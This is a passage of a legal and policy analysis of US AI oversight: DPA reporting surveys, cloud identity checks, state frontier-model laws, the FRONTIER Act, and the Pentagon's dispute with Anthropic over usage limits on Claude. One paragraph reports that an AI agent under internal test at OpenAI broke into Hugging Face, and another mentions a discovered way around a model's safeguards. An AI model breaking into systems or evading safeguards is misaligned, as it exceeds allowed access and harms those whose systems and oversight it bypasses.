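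Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, defends that reading. Section 705 gives the president wide discretion, and nothing in the act limits a survey to a single occasion. The act defines national defense broadly, and presidents have used it well outside weapons production, for example to supply California with natural gas during its 2000–2001 energy crisis. BIS had also assessed the AI industry once before, in 1994. Bullock cites James Baker, a former federal judge, who called the section "clearly written" and its authority "strong," but predicted that using it on AI companies would cause controversy. Defenders can also point out that the president may require companies to keep records, which is normally a continuing duty.

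Critics objected that Biden was using a wartime production law to supervise a technology. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, told BIS that the DPA is an emergency statute that the government should not use in ordinary times for purposes unrelated to defense production. Concerns about the survey power long predate the AI rule. When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the act in 1992, he complained that collecting industrial data under section 705 in peacetime would intrude on the people who own and work in American businesses.

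The emergency argument is weak as a matter of law. Section 705 does not require an emergency, and BIS routinely sends surveys in peacetime.

Critics have a better argument about what a survey is for. BIS's own regulations define one as a request for information that supports an assessment of an industry or technology and "the development of a corresponding study." The September proposal promised an assessment with no end date and did not commit BIS to producing a study. Buchanan's explanation also helps the critics, because ensuring that products are safe for the public is a different aim from ensuring that the military can get them. A court might therefore accept BIS's questions about clusters and the security of weights, which bear directly on supply, but doubt its questions about whether a chatbot could help an amateur make a pathogen. BIS answered that the defense industry has to prepare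 for enemies who use such models. This is plausible, since "national defense" includes homeland security, but it would also justify questions about almost any dangerous product.

BIS also reserved the right to ask about subjects beyond those in the rule, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement to define an inquiry's scope in advance. It could probably have met that requirement by defining the scope of each questionnaire before sending it.

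A judge would not simply defer to BIS's reading of the act after the 2024 Supreme Court decision that also affects challenges to the remote access rule. But Congress expressly gave the president discretion over what information is necessary, so BIS would not have to rely on deference alone. Based on the text, the defenders have the stronger case that companies must answer BIS's questions, even repeatedly. The critics' case would be stronger if BIS used the answers mainly to pressure companies into changing their models, because section 705 authorizes it only to collect information.

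No court considered the question. Probably only a company covered by the rule could have sued, and Bullock thought a lawsuit was unlikely because the leading developers had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. He expected BIS to issue some version of the rule unless the next administration changed course, which it did.

### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

Executive Order 14110 also addressed foreign developers who rent American computing power. In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report to the Commerce Department any customer that trains a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would also have covered customers who rented through foreign resellers. If a laboratory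 in Brazil rented Amazon's servers from a reseller in Singapore, the reseller would have had to identify the laboratory and tell Amazon about any such training run, and Amazon would have had to report it to Commerce.

These duties rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, not the DPA, as Biden told Congress in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). That act lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. The emergency Biden relied on, over cyberattacks from abroad, dated from 2015. Trump had already included identity checks in an order he signed on January 19, 2021, the day before he left office, and Biden added the reports on AI training.

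Section 705 only lets the government collect the information. Under the emergency law, Commerce could also have restricted or banned cloud accounts for a particular foreigner, or for customers from a country that hackers often used as a base.

Cloud companies told Commerce in 2021 that they usually collected an email address and a payment method before opening an account. Some commenters warned that skilled hackers would get around identity checks and that honest foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. The first objection is much weaker for AI training than for hacking, because a customer who wants 100,000 H100s for a month has to negotiate a very expensive contract, while a hacker may need only one server for an afternoon.

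The reports could also miss capable models. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the order applied the duty only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster above the 10²⁰ threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of China's best models, probably took only about a quarter as many operations. Moonshot could therefore have trained it entirely on rented American servers without triggering a report, though the cloud company would still have had to identify Moonshot.

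BIS accepted comments until April 29, 2024, but does not appear to have issued a final rule. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed the instruction to report foreign training runs but did not cancel his own 2021 order, which BIS could still use as a basis for the identity checks.

### What export officials could have learned

Both proposals came from BIS, which also writes the chip rules. Neither proposal's stated main purpose was to improve chip controls, though BIS says most of its industrial base surveys include questions about export controls. The connection to chip controls is clearer from what the reports would have contained.

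Reports on clusters would have shown where the largest groups of chips in the United States were and how much computing power they had. Officials would need that figure to preserve a particular lead over China, and they now rely largely on outside estimates. Reports on weights would have helped with entry 4E091, which used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. BIS would have known which companies had such weights and whether their security was good enough to make a license requirement worthwhile, since the requirement would not stop someone from stealing the weights.

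Test results could have supported controls based on what a model can do rather than the computing power used to train it. At the least, Commerce could have compared results across companies before it restricted Anthropic alone.

The confidentiality rule would have stopped BIS from publishing this information but probably not from using it to write export controls. OpenAI's comment asked BIS to use the reports for the "sole purpose" of ensuring the availability of safe, reliable and effective AI. That limit might have kept BIS from using them in export policy. The request was understandable because a company that expects its answers to lead to new restrictions has a reason to say as little as the law allows.

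The cloud reports would have covered foreign customers' use of chips inside the United States, which BIS could not license. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) described the proposed duties as additional to existing export controls and sanctions. The reports would have shown how much large-scale training foreign developers did in the United States, and so whether restricting it was worth the lost business. The November 2026 rule does not provide this information because its customer checks apply only to data centers abroad.

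## Reporting duties on model developers since 2025

Since President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, no federal rule has required AI developers to report regularly on their models. California, New York and Illinois have passed reporting laws, but by December 2026 only California's was in force. Federal officials can read what developers publish under that law, receive incident reports that California chooses to share, and test models that companies offer voluntarily. They could also send a one-time survey under section 705 of the DPA while that power lasts.

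| Source | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS proposal, 2024 (never final) | Training above 10²⁶ operations or acquiring a very large cluster, or planning to within six months | Training, security of weights, safety tests | BIS | Quarterly notice, then 30 days to answer questions | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Training above 10²⁶ operations, releasing a model, or a critical safety incident | Safety framework, model reports, incidents, risks of internal use | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | At release; every three months for internal use; 15 days for incidents, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Up to $1 million per violation |
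| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | Similar to California's, plus ownership | The public and the Department of Financial Services | Ownership before developing or operating a model; 72 hours for incidents | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2028) | Similar to California's | Similar to California's, plus an independent audit | The public, the state emergency agency and the attorney general | Audit report within 30 days of receipt; 72 or 24 hours for incidents | Civil penalties |
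| Executive order of June 2, 2026 | Advanced cyber capabilities | Access to the model | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | None |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | A company's signature | Findings on its safety controls | A committee of its own board | None | None |

### California's law

SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ training operations as Biden's order and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights. Before releasing a model, they must also publish a report on its capabilities, intended uses and risk assessments.

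Every three months, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential assessments of the catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. This appears to be the only duty in force in the United States that gives a government regular, unpublished information about unreleased models.

Incident reports require much less detail than the answers BIS wanted in 2024. Counsel Stack lists the required contents as the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. California may pass these reports to the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), but the law does not require it to. The reports are exempt from the state's public records act.

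SB 53 also treats the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If hackers working for China copied an American model and nobody got hurt, the developer might not have to report the theft to California, even though export officials would care about it.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act closer to California's law. The main remaining difference is that New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

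New York will also require a large developer to file a statement identifying itself and, if it is privately held, its owners before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state (Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). BIS needs similar information about chip buyers to apply the headquarters test.

Illinois went further by requiring an annual independent audit of developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in the country. The audit covers compliance with the law, including whether the company follows its own framework. This is useful because the state would otherwise have to rely on the company's own account. But a company with a weak framework could still pass that part of the audit by following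 it.

The state may not see much more of the audit than the public does. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the developer publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the state. The developer keeps the full report for the life of the model plus five years, so investigators could at least seek it after an accident.

American companies that sell models in Europe have a comparable duty under the EU's AI Act. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ training operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, low enough to cover a model the size of Llama 3.1. The act does not give the US government a right to see the notices.

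### Voluntary testing under the June 2 order

Executive Order 14409 gives federal agencies something the state laws do not, which is access to a model before its release. The text in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out three steps:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities.
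2. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose the partners who get the model early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

A developer can decline at any step without penalty. The order also bars using its provisions to require a license for new models.

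Direct testing can reveal more than a written report, because officials can try attacks that the developer did not think of or chose not to disclose. But the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, while BIS's 2024 proposal covered a wider range. A model that was dangerous in biology but ordinary at hacking might never qualify for the June process.

The criteria are secret, and Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts them with the EU's public ones. Secrecy is defensible because a published test of hacking ability would help attackers and let developers train for it. But it also means that a developer cannot predict the result, and the government shares its assessments only "as appropriate." The Congressional Research Service adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about models would become a target.

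BIS has no named role in this process. The order involves the Commerce Department through its measurement and testing agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Officials who write export controls would therefore depend on NIST or the NSA to share their findings.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee supervise the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies are specifically supposed to ensure their models do not break into technical systems.

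*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the results go to the board committee, not to the government, and that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could hire different auditors, use different tests and both report success to their boards. The accord may improve safety inside the companies, but federal officials will learn almost nothing from it unless a company volunteers the findings.

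### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive the reports. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers of models above 10²⁶ operations into three levels, each with the duties of the level below it:

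- **Every frontier developer** publishes a report on each new model and reports critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk.
- **Large developers**, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, also publish a safety framework, register their owners, undergo an annual audit and report every three months on the risks of internal use.
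- **Very large developers**, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, also hire a licensed verifier, who sends an assessment to the Under Secretary at least every six months.

The revenue and spending thresholds cover the same three-year period. They would apply to some companies that are not subject to the heaviest state duties, such as a startup with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending. Most reporting failures would carry fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

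The verifiers would have a harder task than Illinois's auditors because they would assess whether a company's precautions are adequate, which the bill defines as making the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to measure either the benefits or the risk, so their findings would depend heavily on whom the Under Secretary licensed.

The bill would also require a developer that redacts a published report to send the Under Secretary the full version. Unlike California's law, it would treat any unauthorized access to a model's weights as an incident, even if nobody is hurt.

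In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. California's law might not have required OpenAI to report the breach, because it counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so it would probably have required a report. The AI Kill Switch Act, a competing bill whose sponsors were responding to the breach, would require developers to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. But it excludes structured testing and covers only systems offered to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so it might not have applied to the breach.

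The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. This is a weakness because strong models such as Kimi K3 probably fall below the threshold already. If training keeps getting more efficient, officials would have to ask Congress to bring such models under the law.

The bill is also relevant to the June orders. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk," provisionally for up to 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes this as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. Commerce could no longer use a private export letter for that purpose, though it might argue that a letter about foreign military intelligence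 rests on different grounds.

### Where the bill stands

The July version would stop states from imposing new duties of the same kind on developers. According to the summary, it targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. On November 19 Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws survive. She had not published the full text when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) appeared on November 29. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize, the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to build its next models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

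The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the president can veto what they pass. In September he dismissed warnings about AI destroying humanity as a hoax (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

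### Reporting through Pentagon contracts

S. 5601, which Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on September 29, would set conditions for Pentagon suppliers rather than regulate the whole industry. It would cover companies that have or seek at least $100 million in Defense Department AI contracts and that either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did.

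These suppliers would report how they vet staff, control access and prevent theft of model weights. The Vanguard USA reports that they would submit this information with their bids and confirm it at least every 90 days. They would have 72 hours to report any acute national security risk, and the secretary of defense would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees. The bill was still in committee when The Vanguard USA described it in October.

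The bill's legal basis is simpler than that of a DPA survey, because a company that dislikes the conditions can give up the contract. That choice also weakens the bill, because a developer that did no Pentagon work would not have to report. For example, the Pentagon left Anthropic out of its May 2026 agreements with eight companies. A contractor that used Claude could still have to report, but it would know much less than Anthropic about who can access the model's weights.

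The bill covers security, so it would help officials judge whether a foreign government could steal a model, but it would not replace the safety tests in BIS's 2024 proposal.

### One training run in Malaysia

Chip rules produce information about hardware and customers, while developers' reports cover what a model can do and how the company protects it. To see how much each would reveal, suppose that in 2027 an American developer rents 60,000 newly delivered H100s from a Malaysian company in Johor and trains a model on them for 60 days. At the efficiency assumed earlier for an H100, the run takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations:

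60,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 60 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶

BIS would know about the chips because the supplier needs a license to ship them to a Malaysian-owned data center. If an American company owned the center, BIS would instead get the number of chips and their TPP from the supplier's monthly report. Officials could then calculate that the site can perform at most about 7.6 × 10²⁶ operations a year, enough for seven training runs at the reporting threshold. They could not tell how many models, if any, had been trained on the chips, because the same chips could be used all year to answer customers' questions. BIS might not know the number of chips delivered before November 2026, since most shipments to Malaysia needed no license.

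When the developer released the model, its reports would give officials its risk assessments and a general description of how it protects model weights. But neither California's law nor the FRONTIER Act requires the developer to state in its published report where it trained the model, how many chips it used or how long the training took. BIS's 2024 proposal would have required the developer to report the training run in advance, and BIS could have asked about the site.

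Neither set of records would show how capable the model was halfway through training or that an employee in Johor had secretly copied the weights. If the company kept the finished model for its own use, its confidential summaries to California might be the only official record of what the model could do.

If the customer were a Chinese developer, the data center's supplier or operator would need a license, because the chips' combined TPP of about 950 million is 79 times the limit in the remote access rule. BIS would therefore learn the customer's name. American reporting laws would add little in practice, because a company in Beijing with no business in California has no reason to file there. US officials would have to wait for the model's release and test it themselves. If the Chinese developer worked through a Singapore startup and the data center failed to notice, BIS could even have the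 wrong name for the customer.

Chip records and model reports are most useful together. The 60,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 48 days, so if a developer rented them for four months and reported no model above the threshold, officials would have reason to ask how it had used them. Comparing the two now would require information from BIS, a California emergency agency and perhaps the NSA. The FRONTIER Act would bring the model reports into the Commerce Department, where BIS already keeps the chip records. It would also limit access to staff with a "specific need to know," so export officials would have to show why they needed the reports.

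### Whether the June orders filled a reporting gap

One explanation for the export-control orders on Anthropic's models is that Commerce had lost its regular source of information and used the strongest tool it had. Some facts support this. According to Mayer Brown, the first order came after another American company warned senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards. When Anthropic disputed the danger, Commerce had no routine reports from competing developers to help it judge whether Anthropic's models were unusual.

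But a reporting duty probably would not have supplied the missing fact. Under the 2024 proposal, BIS could have received Anthropic's test results for Fable 5 before the release, if the model passed the threshold. Those results would have helped officials understand what the model could do without its safeguards, but they might not have included a weakness that an outsider found later. The FRONTIER Act's incident rules might not have helped either, because under the bill, getting past a model's safeguards is an incident only if it leads to something worse, such as serious harm or a loss of control.

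The opposing view is that voluntary testing had already given the government the facts, and that Commerce acted on them. According to the Congressional Research Service, agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to the companies' major new models before and after release. Kessler also told Congress that the June decision was based on the government's own assessment.

Later events give this view some support. On June 26 another developer said it had shown its new models to the government before launch and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners. This did not require an export order. However, it happened two weeks after Anthropic had to turn off its models, so that developer had good reason to cooperate. Testing is hard to call fully voluntary when a developer that refuses might receive a similar letter.

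The agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require the government to publish its findings, so outsiders cannot check Kessler's account. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who want a federal program to evaluate AI systems, wrote in September that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

The claim about a reporting gap is therefore only partly right. Commerce probably lacked comparable information about Anthropic's competitors, and regular reports would have made it easier to show that the company was not being singled out. But the government had a way to test Fable 5 and a specific warning about it from outside. It did not have a clear power to delay or restrict a release when the developer disagreed, and BIS's 2024 proposal would not have provided one.

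## Priority orders and other production powers applied to AI companies

In June 2026 the government stopped Anthropic from supplying two of its models. Less than four months earlier, the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make the company supply Claude on terms the company rejected. The Pentagon never issued that order, so no court has decided whether the act allows it. The act is ordinarily used to put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. That use has a much firmer legal basis and would work for chips and cloud computing as it does for missile parts.

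### How a priority-rated order works

The Pentagon and a few other agencies place priority-rated orders under Title I, following Commerce Department regulations. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* cites a government count of more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders in fiscal years 2018 through 2024, or nearly 1,000 a day.

A rated order must include a rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the company has to follow the regulations. The higher rating, DX, is for the few programs that the Pentagon's leaders consider most urgent, and DO covers the rest. A company fills DX orders first, then DO orders, then unrated ones. It also passes the rating on to its suppliers when it needs parts for a rated order.

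The company has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order. It normally has to accept, and it can't charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order. If it can't meet the delivery date, it must offer the earliest date it can. The grounds for refusing include:

- The buyer will not meet the seller's regularly established terms of sale or payment.
- The company does not supply the product or perform the service.
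- The company makes the product only for its own use and has not sold it in the past two years.

The Commerce Department can override these grounds. The last could matter for AI because developers sometimes use a model internally before they sell it, or never sell it.

Willful disobedience carries the same penalties as refusing a survey: a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

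If a company obeys an order under the act, section 707 prevents its other customers from collecting damages for a delay that results "directly or indirectly from compliance." In 1976 a federal appeals court overturned a verdict of about $24.5 million against the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, which had delivered airliners late partly because of military work for the Vietnam War. But the protection is only a defense in court, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that section 707 does not oblige the government to reimburse a company that ends up paying anyway.

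### An example with rented chips

Suppose an American cloud company has 50,000 H100s and has promised 45,000 of them to commercial customers. The Air Force sends it a DO order for 10,000 H100s for 60 days. The company has only 5,000 free, so it has to take the other 5,000 from its commercial customers.

The cloud company takes the 5,000 chips from a startup that rents 20,000 H100s for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. At the efficiency assumed earlier for an H100, the run would have taken about 145 days. The startup loses 300,000 chip-days (5,000 chips × 60 days), so it finishes about 15 days late. The Air Force pays the normal price, and the startup can't collect damages from the cloud company for the delay.

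If other DO orders were already using all 50,000 chips, the cloud company would have to reject the Air Force's date and offer a later one. A DX order would displace those DO orders.

A rated order changes who gets chips first but does not increase the supply. If the Air Force placed a rated order for new B200s, Nvidia would have to fill it before its commercial customers' orders, but the order would not bind TSMC in Taiwan. Rated orders therefore work best for chips that an American company already has.

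A lapse in the act would not cancel the Air Force's order. Haynes Boone explains that when most of the act lapsed in 2025, agencies could not issue new rated contracts, but companies still had to fill existing ones and kept their protection from lawsuits.

### The Pentagon's demand in February 2026

The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Pentagon originally agreed to the limits on military use in Anthropic's contract, but by September 2025 it wanted Claude for "all lawful uses." Anthropic says it then gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

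In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts within 180 days. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to invoke the DPA to use its software without its consent. They gave Anthropic until that Friday to comply.

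The Pentagon's case was about who makes military decisions. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. But he said it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions," AP reported. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, later made a more practical version of this argument. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses leaves commanders uncertain about a system they depend on.

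Amodei objected to the uses themselves, warning about fully autonomous armed drones and AI-assisted surveillance that could track dissent. The word "lawful" did not resolve Anthropic's concerns, because the law on both subjects has gaps and the Pentagon's own lawyers would usually be the first to interpret it.

If the Pentagon did not want to use Claude in these ways, the two limits would have had little practical effect on it. The Pentagon's argument is stronger for borderline cases, such as a missile defense system that has to react faster than a person can, because a dispute over the contract could arise during an operation. A contract could have defined such cases in advance, but Anthropic would still have had a say in them.

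### The ban and the two court cases

By Thursday the Pentagon was backing away from the DPA. In his final warning, Parnell mentioned only ending the partnership and labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. According to Lawfare, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that it would keep serving the military during a six-month transition.

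The formal designations followed in March under two procurement laws. They let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic and stop contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts, which reached different results.

| Date (2026) | California case (10 U.S.C. 3252) | Washington case (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| By April 8 | Judge temporarily blocks the wider federal ban | Appeals court refuses to suspend the designation |
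| August 27 | Judge strikes down the designation | Still pending |
| September 25 | – | Appeals court upholds the designation, 2–1 |
| October 13 | – | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |
| November 18 | – | Government opposes a rehearing |

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had broken the procurement law and had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record the government submitted to justify its actions as "slim."

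The appeals court in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions but was applying a different statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it from doing work the department considered authorized and necessary. He reasoned that a supply-chain risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

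Some of the evidence for that fear was thin. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Nearly every software supplier can send updates, which supports Anthropic's complaint that the court turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that presumptively covers every contractor. But few suppliers have openly refused to support uses that their military customer considers lawful.

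The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and keep it out of contractors' military work, but it does not bar other agencies from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. As of November 20, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

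Neither case tested the DPA, because the government had chosen to stop buying from Anthropic rather than force it to sell. Each of the two threats makes the other harder to justify to a judge, since one treated Claude as too risky to use and the other as too important to do without. Critics thought the threats contradicted each other, but a military can depend on a product while distrusting its supplier, and the six-month transition suggests that the Pentagon did both.

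### Delivering the existing product first

Whether the DPA could have forced Anthropic to comply depends on what the Pentagon would have ordered. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes priority access to a product from broader demands on the company.

If the military had wanted priority access to the same Claude that other customers use, it could almost certainly have used a rated order. Title I covers services as well as goods, and agencies regularly use it for software. A shortage of computing power would have given the Pentagon a reason to do this. If Anthropic could serve only 1,000 requests a second and customers sent 1,500, a rated order would have required it to answer the military's requests first.

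Such an order would have been useless in this dispute, because the Pentagon already had access to Claude. It wanted the two limits removed.

### Delivering it on different terms

The Pentagon could have demanded the same model under a contract without the limits. Anthropic would probably have refused, arguing that the Pentagon would not meet its regularly established terms of sale. The government could have replied that Anthropic had no fixed terms for the military, since it had written a special usage policy for government customers and had already given up most of the restrictions. Commerce could also have overridden the refusal.

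The government's other route was the allocation power, which lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate. Rozenshtein thinks this wording arguably favors the government. He cites Charlie Bullock, who defended the legality of Biden's reporting rule, as saying that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk."

The government has less support from past practice. James Baker, a former federal judge, found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when the government rationed metals such as aluminum and copper. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, told AP that no one had ever used the act to dictate a company's terms of service.

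Commerce's regulations are another obstacle because they reserve allocation for cases in which supply is too short for priority orders to meet the military's needs, or in which those orders would seriously disrupt the civilian economy. Claude was not scarce in that sense. Commerce could change the regulations, but a rushed change aimed at one company would have invited the kind of retaliation claim that Anthropic later won in California.

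The statute's broad wording makes this demand plausible, but the government would have had to apply an almost unused power to a problem other than a shortage. A judge could reasonably have ruled for either side.

### Making a changed model

Claude might have refused some of the Pentagon's requests even under a new contract, because developers train models to refuse certain requests and changing a contract doesn't change the model. The Pentagon might then have had to order Anthropic to retrain Claude.

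This would have been the hardest demand to defend, because a company can refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. But the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security believe the act can force a company to accept a contract for a product it doesn't normally make. In March 2020, Trump invoked the act to make General Motors accept a contract for ventilators. The company was already preparing to build them with a ventilator manufacturer and did not go to court, so the case shows only that a president has claimed this power.

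Baker believes that if Congress wanted to give the government this power, the law should clearly say so. The Supreme Court has strengthened his position by requiring clear authorization from Congress when the executive branch claims vast powers under vague wording, as it did in striking down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government could point to the act's definition of services, which includes the development of a critical technology item. That supports the argument that the act covers development work in general, but not that a company must accept work it has never offered.

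The closest court precedent is the FBI's attempt to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In 2016 a magistrate judge in New York rejected one such request because Congress had not given the government that authority. The FBI had relied on an old law that lets courts issue orders in support of their other work. The DPA expressly authorizes compulsion, so the Pentagon would have started with a stronger legal argument than the FBI had.

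Anthropic could also have argued that its training decisions are speech, and that the government can't force it to build a model expressing values it rejects. The Supreme Court accepted in 2024 that some decisions about what an algorithm shows people are protected speech, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. A model's refusal to select a target looks less like speech than its answer to a political question does.

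The September ruling on the supply-chain label would help Anthropic here. The majority relied on the company's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude." If the restrictions are part of the model, a Claude without them is more clearly a different product, and the government would have more trouble presenting its demand as a change of terms.

### The threat as leverage

A company that receives a DPA order it considers illegal would probably obey under protest and ask a judge to suspend it within days, because disobedience is a crime. The government does not need to win that case if the threat alone makes the company agree. Rozenshtein noted that other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Anthropic's refusal shows that such pressure does not always work, although the company lost Pentagon business as a result.

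People with different views of the act also objected to the threat. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, both Democrats, warned that using the act against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The lawyers Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) called the threat probably the most expansive attempt at AI regulation in American history, and noted that it came from an administration that had promised to cut regulation. Many Republicans had earlier called Biden's reporting rule an overreach, though it would only have required developers to answer questions.

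### Title III money for chips, minerals and power

Title III works by paying companies, so it avoids most of these disputes. It can also increase supply, which a rated order cannot. Its connection to AI has mostly been indirect.

In March 2023 President Biden made Title III money available for printed circuit boards and advanced packaging, the process that joins a processor to its memory. The White House planned to spend $50 million. Most federal money for chip factories has come from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided $39 billion for manufacturing incentives.

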